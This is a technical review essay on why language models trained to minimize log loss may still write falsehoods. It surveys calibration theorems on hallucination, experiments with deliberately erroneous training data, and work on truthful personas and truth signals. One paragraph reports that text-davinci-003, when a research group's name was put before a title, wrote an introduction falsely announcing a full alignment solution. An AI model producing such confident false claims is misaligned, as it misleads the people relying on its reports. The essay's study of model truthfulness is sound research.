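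The hopeful argument therefore shows that a perfect predictor would contain a great deal of truth in some form, but not that it would state that truth. Yudkowsky himself compares the predictor to an actress who knows a man so well that she can predict his mistakes, and who makes them when she plays him even though they aren't her own.

For example, suppose a child regularly forgets to carry when adding, and a page of the child's homework has reached "47 + 38 =". A model that can add and can also recognize the pattern in the earlier sums will predict 75. A model that can only add will predict 85 and have a higher loss. Log loss therefore favors the model that uses arithmetic to produce a false answer.

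*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example of a real model distinguishing a fact from a person's belief about it. The prompt described someone called Pat watching a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped together in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt said Pat was a physicist, GPT-3's text-davinci-002 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. The model had some post-training, and one example proves little about models in general. The text could also have ended with Pat's prediction, without the correction, and probably would have if Pat had been the narrator.

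### Prompting for a reliable author

If a model can write as Pat or as a physicist, a user might get the truth by asking for the physicist. G. and Lindsey describe a common view, which they credit to Janus and to Shanahan and colleagues, that base models are simulators that can play any character in their training data and have no identity of their own. On this view, the model's knowledge is available, and the problem is choosing the right character.

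The hidden-information formula expresses this if h is the author:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | author, prompt) P(author | prompt)

The sum runs over all the authors who might have written the prompt. Andreas trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia to show that models can learn such a mixture. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed another, and a third from authors who believed both sets, including the contradictions. No article named its author. The trained network still wrote nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of article, and its internal state after five tokens revealed the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first group, 89% of the articles it wrote matched that group's beliefs. Andreas concludes that when a model is trained on people who disagree,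 only the authors it imitates have beliefs about the disputed points, and the model has none of its own.

The invented brain question shows how much a prompt could reduce errors without changing the model or its loss. The error rate was 60% because most occurrences of the question were on forum pages, which gave the false answer 80% of the time, compared with 10% for reference works. Suppose the user adds a heading above the question, and that heading is 20 times as common in reference works as on forums. The chance that the page is a reference work then rises from two in seven to eight in nine, and the error rate falls to 18%. With greedy decoding, the error rate falls to zero because the true answer is now the most likely.

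Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that a model could learn a general "truthful persona" from features that truthful authors share, such as a formal style, and apply it to topics on which it has seen few reliable pages. They argue that this works only if truthful authors share recognizable features. If one author is right about medicine and another about law, and nothing else connects them, the model has no common persona to learn.

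A prompt may also lead the model to imitate authors the user didn't want. Few web pages consist of a plain question and a careful answer. "What happens if you smash a mirror?" could open a list of superstitions, an article debunking them, a quiz or a ghost story, and the prompt doesn't indicate which the user wants. Adding "Here is the truth" might make things worse, because such claims are rare in reference works. If a heading is twice as common on forums as in reference works, adding it to the prompt raises the error rate in the brain example from 60% to 68%.

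The content of a prompt is also evidence about its author. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe rutabagas are sentient, but the next words must come from someone who does or is pretending to. The model may have sampled the word "sentient" itself, in which case an unlucky sample has determined what kind of author it imitates in the rest of the text.

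Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explain why better wording can't fully solve this. They compare the collection of training text to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt can specify what the camera shows but not the facts behind it. Someone can put "Reviewed by three professors" at the top of a page that no professor has read, so the model has to allow for the possibility that the line is false. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding each page's web address and date to the training text, so users could ask for a particular trusted site. They note that these labels are also only observations, which someone could fake or get wrong.

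In a trial by Hubinger and colleagues, prompting for a better author produced a less truthful text. They gave text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend). The model began by writing that there is no single solution. When they put the name of a research group, ARC, before the title, the model wrote an introduction announcing that the report presents a full solution, though none existed. They point out that nobody can tell from such a text whether it is the model's best attempt.

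Even when a prompt selects the best authors, they share the errors of their time. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, and experts can agree on something false. Medical textbooks of the 1970s attributed stomach ulcers mainly to stress and acid, but researchers later traced most ulcers to a bacterium. A perfect minimizer for text from 1975 might be able to infer an infection from the case reports and laboratory notes in that text. If asked to continue a textbook chapter on the causes of ulcers, it would still write about stress and acid, because that is what textbooks of the time contained.

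A user could try to get around this by asking for a textbook from the future. Hubinger and colleagues think that current models mostly respond to such prompts with what a present-day writer would write under a future date. They found that text-davinci-002 often classified a newspaper article as inauthentic when it was dated after 2022, even though it had classified the same article as authentic with an earlier date. If the data distribution contains only text that people have already written, that classification is correct. Every page in it dated 2050 is a forecast, a story or a mistake, written by someone who knows no more about 2050 than anyone else does today.

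## Theorems on errors learned from error-free text

False statements on the web are one reason a language model might write something false. To exclude that reason, Kalai and Vempala (2024) assumed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that every training document is true. They proved that a model trained on a finite sample of such documents will still state falsehoods if its probabilities match the data well. For some kinds of fact, it will do so at a rate close to the fraction of training documents that contain a fact found in no other training document.

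### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They call it arbitrary because no one can work out whether it happened without reading about it. They see no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, which follow from a rule, such as 17 being smaller than 252,395.

In their setting, the training set consists of n documents drawn independently from the data distribution. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and every fact is true. The model then writes documents without a prompt.

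Some facts that people write about will be missing from the sample. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how often new documents will contain them. If one document is removed from the sample at random, its fact is missing from the rest only if no other document contains it. The chance that the next document will contain a missing fact is therefore roughly the number of facts that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the number of documents, n. Kalai and Vempala call this the monofact rate, and later work calls it the singleton rate. If 200 of 1,000 posts about lunch describe a lunch that no other post mentions, about 20% of future posts will describe lunches missing from the sample.

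A model that predicts well has to allow for those future posts, so it should give about 20% of its probability to lunches that aren't in its training data. But it can't separate the lunches that took place from the far larger number of possible ones that didn't, so nearly all the new lunches it describes will never have happened.

Kalai and Vempala state this requirement as a form of calibration. They group statements by how likely the model is to generate them, and compare each group's share of the model's output with its share of real text. A model that only reproduces its training documents never invents a lunch, but it is badly calibrated because it gives no probability to the new lunches that will appear in a fifth of future posts.

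Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term is tiny for most arbitrary facts, and the last is small for any large training set. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption would be wrong for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model could make fewer errors by learning their habits.

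In general, the lower bound cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorizes the training facts and spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen statements. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate, although it would be useless as a language model.

How often a calibrated model can be expected to invent facts depends on the kind of fact. If half of all lunch posts describe a lunch mentioned only once, the model can be expected to invent about half of the lunches it describes. Articles and books are usually mentioned more than once, since even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. The well-known tendency of language models to invent references therefore needs another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model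 has to store many other kinds of information besides titles.

### Writing compared with judging

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know", and to errors unrelated to rare facts. They published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. Their method compares writing with a task they call "Is it valid?", in which a program reads a text and decides whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test texts come from the data distribution, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are drawn at random from E, the set of all plausible errors.

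Any language model can serve as such a program. It classifies a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. With V as the set of valid texts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The calibration gap δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts that the program classifies as valid and the total probability of those texts in the data.

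The proof has a separate step for each of the program's two kinds of mistake. When the program classifies an error as valid, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|. This is more than twice the error's share of the test, which is 1/(2|E|) because the errors split half of the test equally.

Now suppose that the program classifies some valid texts as errors, and that these texts make up 30% of the data and therefore 15% of the test. The total probability that the model gives to texts at or below the threshold must be within δ of 30%. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, so the model writes errors with a probability of at least 30% minus |V|/|E| and δ. The 30% is again twice the share of the test that the program got wrong.

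For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The program classifies all the dates as errors and is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test. The misclassification rate is 1/2 and δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

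The bound applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time.

### Why the calibration gap is small after training

A model with a large δ can make few errors without violating the bound. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and its δ is close to 1 if people rarely write those words.

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that minimizing log loss makes δ small. Let A be the set of texts that the model rates above the threshold. Multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor s, then rescale all its probabilities so that they add up to 1. The log loss becomes

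L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln[1 + (s − 1) p̂(A)]

The slope of this curve at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. Suppose the model gives the texts in A a total probability of 0.9, but they make up 0.8 of the data. Setting s to 0.44 would bring the total to 0.8 and lower the loss by 0.044 nats.

The argument needs only a local minimum, so it applies better to real training than a result about the perfect minimizer would. But it assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before post-training suggest that it was well calibrated. A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

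The argument is weaker when applied to a single kind of fact. If only one document in a million states a birthday, a calibration gap of 0.1 on birthdays changes the slope of the overall loss by 0.0000001. This small change provides little pressure to remove the gap during training. Kalai and Vempala's bound for several kinds of fact therefore uses a separate miscalibration term for each kind.

### The bound worked out for birthdays

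For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training text contains either this answer or "I don't know". They count a prompt as a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples. With probability at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

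error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate, again with probability at least 99%, is at most

singleton rate − singleton rate/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

when every prompt has the same number of wrong answers. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.2 and δ is zero. With a million training examples, the lower bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 0.077.

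| Training examples | No calibrated model errs less than | One calibrated algorithm errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.193 | 0.200 |

The lower bound rises with sample size because chance has less effect in a larger sample and the example keeps the singleton rate at 0.2. This rise does not mean that more text makes a model worse. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

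Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is a fair approximation for very large samples, but the exact bound is always somewhat lower.

In practice, more text would usually lower the singleton rate, though perhaps very slowly. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of the distinct items appear only once, however large the collection. The singleton rate can still fall in such cases because its denominator is the number of examples, not the number of distinct facts. Suppose there are infinitely many facts and the i-th most common has probability proportional to 1/i^1.1. For a large number of examples N, the singleton rate is then proportional to N^(−1/11). A hundred times as much text would lower it from 0.2 to about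 0.13, and lowering it to 0.02 would take a hundred billion times as much.

Allowing the answer "I don't know" doesn't remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid, but their calibrated algorithm, like the perfect minimizer in Anna's case, gives that answer only as often as it appears in the training text, whether or not that text includes the birthday in question.

### Limited models and hard problems

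A shortage of data is not the only reason why a model may fail to tell valid answers from errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound for models of limited design on multiple-choice questions. If each prompt has C possible answers and exactly one is valid,

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × (lowest misclassification rate that any model of this design can achieve)

This bound contains no δ, so it applies to badly calibrated models too. In the earlier example of "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2. A trigram model used as a classifier can do no better there than a coin toss, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. A model that used more of the preceding words would get this example right, but Kalai and colleagues note that the data such models need grows exponentially with the number of words they use.

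Kalai and colleagues give letter counting as a modern example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, and infer that V3's errors came more from the model than from a lack of information. The task is hard for V3 partly because it receives the word as four tokens and has to recover the letters.

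Some questions are too hard for any practical computer, even with plentiful data and a flexible model. Kalai and colleagues imagine training text that pairs encrypted messages with their correct decryptions. If the encryption is secure, no feasible program can tell a correct pair from an incorrect one much better than by guessing. When there are a million possible messages, a calibrated model that cannot break the code at all must give the wrong decryption at least 99.9998% of the time, minus δ. The perfect minimizer would give the right one, just as it would factor the large numbers in Yudkowsky's example.

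### Why the exact optimum makes no errors here

Kalai and colleagues point out that an exact copy of an error-free distribution makes no errors, though learning one would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also write that a model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated, but δ, their measure of miscalibration, is zero for an exact copy.

The two statements are compatible because the bound also depends on the misclassification rate. An exact copy gives every error a probability of zero, so the program built from it never classifies an error as valid. The program misclassifies only extremely rare valid texts, which make up at most |V|/|E| of the data, so the bound is zero or negative. Calibration therefore forces a model to make errors only when it can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

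A model trained on error-free text doesn't know someone's birthday because it lacks the data, and it names a date anyway because it was trained to minimize log loss. Changing the objective could reduce such errors without any new facts. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would make no errors on the questions it answers, but it would predict web text very badly.

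These results are consistent with the earlier example, in which every page about a friend called Anna gave the right date and the perfect minimizer still gave users wrong ones, because the two differ in which answers count as valid. Kalai and colleagues judge whether an answer is valid from the prompt and the answer alone, and assume that every answer in the training data is valid for the prompt before it. After "My friend Anna's birthday is", the data contain all 365 dates, each true of a different Anna. If all of them count as valid, the model makes no errors by definition, but someone asking about one particular Anna can still get the wrong date. If only her birthday counts as valid, most of the training answers are errors for this prompt, and the theorem's assumption fails.

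Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which they call "latent context". In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. They leave extending the theory to such cases for future work. They also call it unrealistic to assume that the training data contain dialogues with the same mix of prompts that users will write, and they expect higher error rates when that assumption fails.

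More text can supply a missing birthday when a name refers to only one person, but more pages about other women called Anna only improve the model's estimate of how their birthdays are distributed.

### An experiment with film facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the singleton rate and calibration affect errors. They took film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To vary the singleton rate, they repeated each fact a random number of times drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that a few facts recurred very often and most seldom did. They then trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts drawn from this collection. The model generated 10,000 statements, and they counted any that did not match a true fact as a hallucination.

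As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, even though the hallucination rate is only half the singleton rate, because the models also became less calibrated as singletons became more common. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the exact inequality. They found that the size of each effect varied considerably with the type of model and the data.

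The bigram model's limits probably explain part of the rise. When it picks a year, it can use only the genre, so it may combine a real film with the wrong year even if it has seen that film many times. Samples with more singletons also contain more distinct facts, which gives the model more ways to mix them up. The experiment therefore doesn't separate errors due to missing facts from those due to a poor model.

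Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models while keeping the singleton rate fixed. They chose a subset of the training facts and counted each pair of neighbouring items in those facts one extra time. This shifted probability towards facts the model had seen and away from new combinations. Giving extra weight to every fact would have no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on relative counts.

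They tried the same approach on transformers, repeating some of the examples while fine-tuning on short biographies. Across their experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. With ordinary training, accuracy gradually improved but the hallucination rate stayed high.

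These results suggest that a model can make fewer errors when its probabilities match the data less closely. They also bear on the common practice of removing duplicates from training text, which turns repeated facts into singletons. But the models learned from small collections of true statements. On the web, repeating a random 5% of documents would reinforce any falsehoods in them.

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true distribution p, so nobody can measure Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration directly. Miao and Kearns proved a version of the bound that replaces the miscalibration with √(D/2) and adds an allowance for sampling error. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training frequencies and the model's probabilities, after grouping statements to which the model assigns about the same probability. This quantity closely tracked the true miscalibration in their bigram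 experiments.

### Are errors inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem does not prove hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce errors while making the model somewhat less calibrated. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made the stronger claim that it is inevitable in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using an argument from the theory of computation. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues state a stronger form of the theorem but dispute its practical importance.

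The theorem treats a language model as a computer program that gives one fixed answer to every question. We can list all such programs in order, and all possible questions too. We can then choose a correct answer to the first question that differs from the first program's answer, a correct answer to the second that differs from the first two programs' answers, and so on. The hundredth program is then wrong on the hundredth question and on every later one. In a world with these correct answers, every program is wrong on infinitely many questions, however its developers trained it.

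This proof method, called a diagonal argument, constructs the truth specifically so that every program fails. It doesn't show that the facts people ask about have this structure, or that anyone ever asks the questions a program gets wrong. Suppose people ask question number i with probability 1/2^i. A program that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error less than once in a million questions.

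Suzuki and colleagues proved that, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question, enough correct training examples can bring the probability of a wrong answer as close to zero as desired. Their proof uses a program that memorizes question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty text for any question it has not seen. They conclude that any trouble hallucinations cause in practice is due to the data or the algorithm, not to the diagonal argument.

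Under the paper's formula, this guarantee requires more than 10^30 examples to cover questions of up to 20 characters written with 26 letters and a space. The paper shows that this number can't be reduced much without assumptions about language or truth, but says that real models may need far fewer examples because they can exploit patterns.

Neither theorem settles whether a perfect minimizer of log loss would be truthful. The diagonal argument covers only computable models, and the perfect minimizer need not be computable. The argument also has to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer to infinitely many questions, because the models it covers include a program that always gives that reply. If declining to answer counts as truthful, that program is truthful, and so is Suzuki and colleagues' memorizing program, which repeats correct answers and otherwise returns nothing.

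### Validity and breadth

A model that avoids all errors by hardly ever answering also fails to produce many valid texts. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies whether a model can learn to produce only valid texts (consistency) while remaining able to produce all of them (breadth).

Kalavasis and colleagues studied training algorithms that receive random examples from an unknown set of valid texts. The algorithm is given a list of candidate sets, possibly infinite, that includes the correct one. As the number of examples grows, a consistent algorithm becomes ever less likely to produce a model that can generate anything invalid, while an algorithm with breadth becomes ever more likely to produce one that can generate every valid text missing from the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that some algorithm can always learn to generate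 only valid new texts, but their algorithm lost breadth as it learned. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most lists of candidates, no algorithm in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both consistency and breadth.

Suppose, for example, that the valid texts are either all the whole numbers or all but one, and that every training example is valid. If 17 has not appeared, it may be the exception or just rare. A model risks an error if it can generate 17, and may leave out a valid number if it cannot. More examples may show that 17 is valid, but there will always be other numbers that have not appeared.

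Log loss favours breadth in this dilemma because it infinitely penalizes a model that gives zero probability to a text that can occur. When the data are free of errors, the perfect minimizer has both properties, since it gives positive probability to every valid text and to no others. The theorem instead concerns what an algorithm can learn from examples, even as their number grows without limit.

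The result also allows errors to become very rare. A model trained on n examples could repeat a random one of them with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise sample from a distribution that includes every possible text. This model has breadth, and its error rate is at most 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It still fails Kalavasis and colleagues' test, because they count a model as inconsistent if it has any chance of producing an invalid text.

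Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can achieve both consistency and breadth for any such list of candidates if it receives invalid texts labelled as invalid. In the number example, one label marking 17 as invalid would settle the question. Ordinary training on web text provides no such labels.

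## Training experiments with known true and false statements

Nobody can list which statements on the web are true, so it is hard to tell whether a web-trained model favours true statements or only common ones. Some researchers have therefore written the training text themselves, deciding what counted as true and how often the text would contradict it, and then tested the trained models. None of these models reached the lowest possible loss, so they could have favoured the truth even though a perfect minimizer would only copy the data.

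### Why copying the data scores 50%

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters on worked solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Half of the solutions were correct and half were wrong. In the main set of training texts, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one.

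One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In some training sets, the wrong solution contained a random error that gave, for example, 2x + 11. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One such rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c and the answer to this problem becomes 2x + 5.

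A perfect minimizer would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases, because half of the solutions are correct. With the consistent rule, the other 0.5 goes to a single false answer. With random slips, it is divided among all the answers that a slip could produce. Krestnikov listed all of these and measured the correct answer's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors]

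A model that matches the frequencies in the data scores exactly 50%, whatever the number of possible errors. A score above 50% means the model gives the correct answer more probability than its frequency in the data. A score below 50% is harder to interpret, since a model that hasn't learned the mathematics will also score low.

Comparing the correct answer with only one error would be misleading. If half of the solutions are wrong and the errors are split equally among ten slips, the perfect minimizer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each slip 0.05. The correct answer is then more probable than any single slip, even though half of the model's samples are wrong. This would hold even if 90% of the solutions, and so 90% of the samples, were wrong, because the correct answer would have a probability of 0.10 and each slip 0.09.

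### Random errors and consistent ones

When the errors were random slips, the correct answer's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. It was 59.4% at the same size with a second set of texts, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution. The preference looked much larger in the comparison with a single error, where the correct answer won 87.4% of pairs in the main set.

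The preference disappeared with a consistent false rule. The share was 50.1% on the second set of texts. On the main set, it ranged from 46.7% to 49.3% across model sizes when Krestnikov compared answers of equal length.

Models below 86 million parameters gave mixed results. On the main set, the share with random slips was 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 44.1% at 26 million, but on the second set it was 57.6% at 12 million. The low figures don't show a preference for errors, since on a related set of problems a 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1% even when its training text contained no errors.

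Krestnikov then trained larger models, using a more recent design, Qwen3, and tested them on problems absent from the training text. The table gives the correct answer's share as a percentage. A model that copied the data would score between 50 and 51.3 in the first three rows and 100 in the last. Scores in the first three rows can exceed 50 because some errors happen to produce the correct answer.

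| Errors in the training text | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One consistent rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Chosen by one digit of the problem | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| None | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

In the third row, the false answer to a multiplication was the true product plus a number from a fixed list of ten, chosen according to the last digit of one of the factors. For example, if 6 is added when that digit is 3, the false answer to 14 × 23 is 328 instead of 322. A model can learn this pattern, and with these false answers the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%.

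At 474 million parameters, the models still preferred the correct answer to the list's false answer, giving it 65.1% of the probability when Krestnikov compared only those two. Its share of all answers fell below 50% because the models also gave probability to other wrong answers. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had shifted towards the false system or had become less sure of the right answer.

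The result depended on whether the models could learn the pattern. When two or three digits determined which error appeared, the share at 474 million parameters was about 49%. When all the numbers in the problem determined it, in a way that no model learned, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors. Errors that follow a strict rule can therefore act like random errors for a model that can't find the rule. A perfect minimizer would find it and divide its probability equally between the correct answer and the prescribed false one.

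When the false rule was consistent, the model usually gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one if false solutions were more common. Krestnikov tested this only in the smallest model, with a single false answer per problem. The false answer had the higher probability in 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of problems when 80% did. A perfect minimizer would rank the false answer first in every problem in both cases, though its samples would be false only 60% and 80% of the time.

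Consistent substitutions in ordinary prose had a similar effect. Krestnikov replaced names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs using one fixed list, so each name always became the same other name. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original version the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### The preference for truth as a departure from the optimum

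Log loss is strictly proper, so any share other than 50% raises the model's expected loss above the minimum. A share of 59% raises it by at least 0.016 nats, counting all the errors as a single alternative to the correct answer.

This suggests, though Krestnikov's measurements don't show it, that a model close enough to the lowest loss would have no preference for truth, since any such preference in these experiments is a departure from the optimum. The share of 43% is also a departure, in the opposite direction. The larger models' shares don't move steadily towards 50%, but this doesn't test the inference, because those models saw less than half of their training text and may not have been closer to the minimum.

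The inference concerns probabilities, not the answers that greedy decoding picks. When errors are random, each one is much less likely than the correct answer, so greedy decoding from the perfect minimizer would usually give the correct answer. If the errors instead follow a consistent false rule, the false answer and the correct one are equally likely.

Trained models showed part of this difference. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random slips and 35.5% after training with a consistent rule. Neither version solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems, so a lack of skill probably caused many of the remaining errors.

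*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes a related experiment in which models with the GPT-2 architecture were trained on web text with varying amounts of incorrect data added. Loss on clean text rose only slightly, even when half the data was incorrect, although keeping training stable required changes to the training settings.

This result could come from copying the data rather than from a tendency to ignore errors. If half of the training texts are clean, the perfect minimizer gives every clean text at least half the probability it would have if the incorrect texts were removed. Its loss on the whole text therefore rises by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the text is. A model could write incorrect text half the time and still show only a small rise in loss on clean text.

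### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on comparing the correct answer with one error. It reported that correct answers scored better in 83.1% of pairs with random errors, and in 66.7% when nine solutions in ten were wrong. The later version introduced the share over all possible errors and withdrew three claims.

In Krestnikov's experiment, the model's apparent preference for truth grew as the false system became more complicated because the false answers' probability was divided among more alternatives. When the number of false rules increased from one to ten, the correct answer's success rate in pairs rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but its share of the total probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%.

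Krestnikov also withdrew two other claims. The first was that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance, a result that occurred because the false answers were shorter. The second was that the preference appears in models of every size. The title still refers to compression, the idea that training favours rules with a short description, but Krestnikov now treats this as an interpretation that the experiments don't measure.

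The finding about consistent rules has an exception. A single false rule constructed differently left the correct answer with 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and nobody has explained why it did worse than the others. In another experiment, Krestnikov added result-checking steps to the problems. Correct answers then won 70.9% of pairs against a consistent rule in the smallest model, although he did not measure their share of the total probability. Many false beliefs on the web also conflict with text on other subjects, so this case may matter more in practice than the isolated rule.

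Krestnikov worked alone, and most results above a billion parameters come from two training runs each. Model design may also affect the scores. With random errors, a GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters scored 51.2%, while a Qwen3 model of about the same size scored 56.8%. The largest model was far smaller than those behind current assistants.

### How one statement helps to predict the next

In Krestnikov's texts, the problems gave no clue whether a correct or a wrong solution would follow. Web text often does contain clues, and one may be whether the preceding sentences are true. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to make another false claim. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false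 ones near other false ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that false assertions cluster in news articles. As evidence, they used a collection of articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked certainly false in 0.09% of pairs, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent.

However, the labels do not identify false assertions. For *MAVEN-Fact*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge from the text alone whether an event had happened. In "The two countries never signed the treaty", the signing is labelled certain-false, but the sentence may well be true. The articles also come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the collection. The figures show that reports of things that did not happen cluster together, but not that false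 assertions do. The hypothesis remains plausible, but this count is not evidence for it.

Ravfogel and colleagues also calculated how much a model would gain if the hypothesis were true. In their artificial text, each example makes two statements, such as the capital of one country followed by the capital of another. Both statements are correct with probability ρ. Otherwise, both answers are drawn at random from a list of A possible answers.

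Consider the second answer when A is large. A model that doesn't use the first statement should give the correct answer a probability of about ρ and divide the remaining 1 − ρ among all the others. Its expected loss is

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/A] = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln A

where H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) is called the binary entropy. A model that can tell which kind of example it is reading has no loss on the true ones and a loss of ln A on the random ones, or (1 − ρ) ln A on average. The difference is H(ρ). It is largest when half of the examples are true, at 0.69 nats, and falls to 0.33 nats when 90% are true and 0.056 nats when 99% are.

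H(ρ) is thus the reduction in loss from working out whether the text so far is true. It quantifies the earlier argument that truth helps prediction.

### A truth signal that leads to falsehoods

A model lowers its log loss by matching the truthfulness of the preceding text. Suppose there are 512 possible answers, and 99% of the training examples are true while the rest have random answers. After a false first statement, the perfect minimizer predicts a random second answer, so it gives the correct one a probability of only 1/512. Its next statement is almost certainly false, even though it has learned all the facts and can detect the error.

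Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on text with these proportions and found that they learned in two stages. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the models had memorized the facts and gave the correct second answer a probability near 1, even when the first statement was false. After about 7,500 batches, a simple classifier could tell true examples from false ones using the models' internal state. At about the same time, the models began to give the correct second answer a lower probability when the first statement was false.

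Further training thus lowered the loss and made the models less truthful after a false statement. Earlier in training, the models had been more truthful in these cases because they had not yet learned the pattern. This agrees with the inference from Krestnikov's experiments, though here the departure from the optimum disappeared during training.

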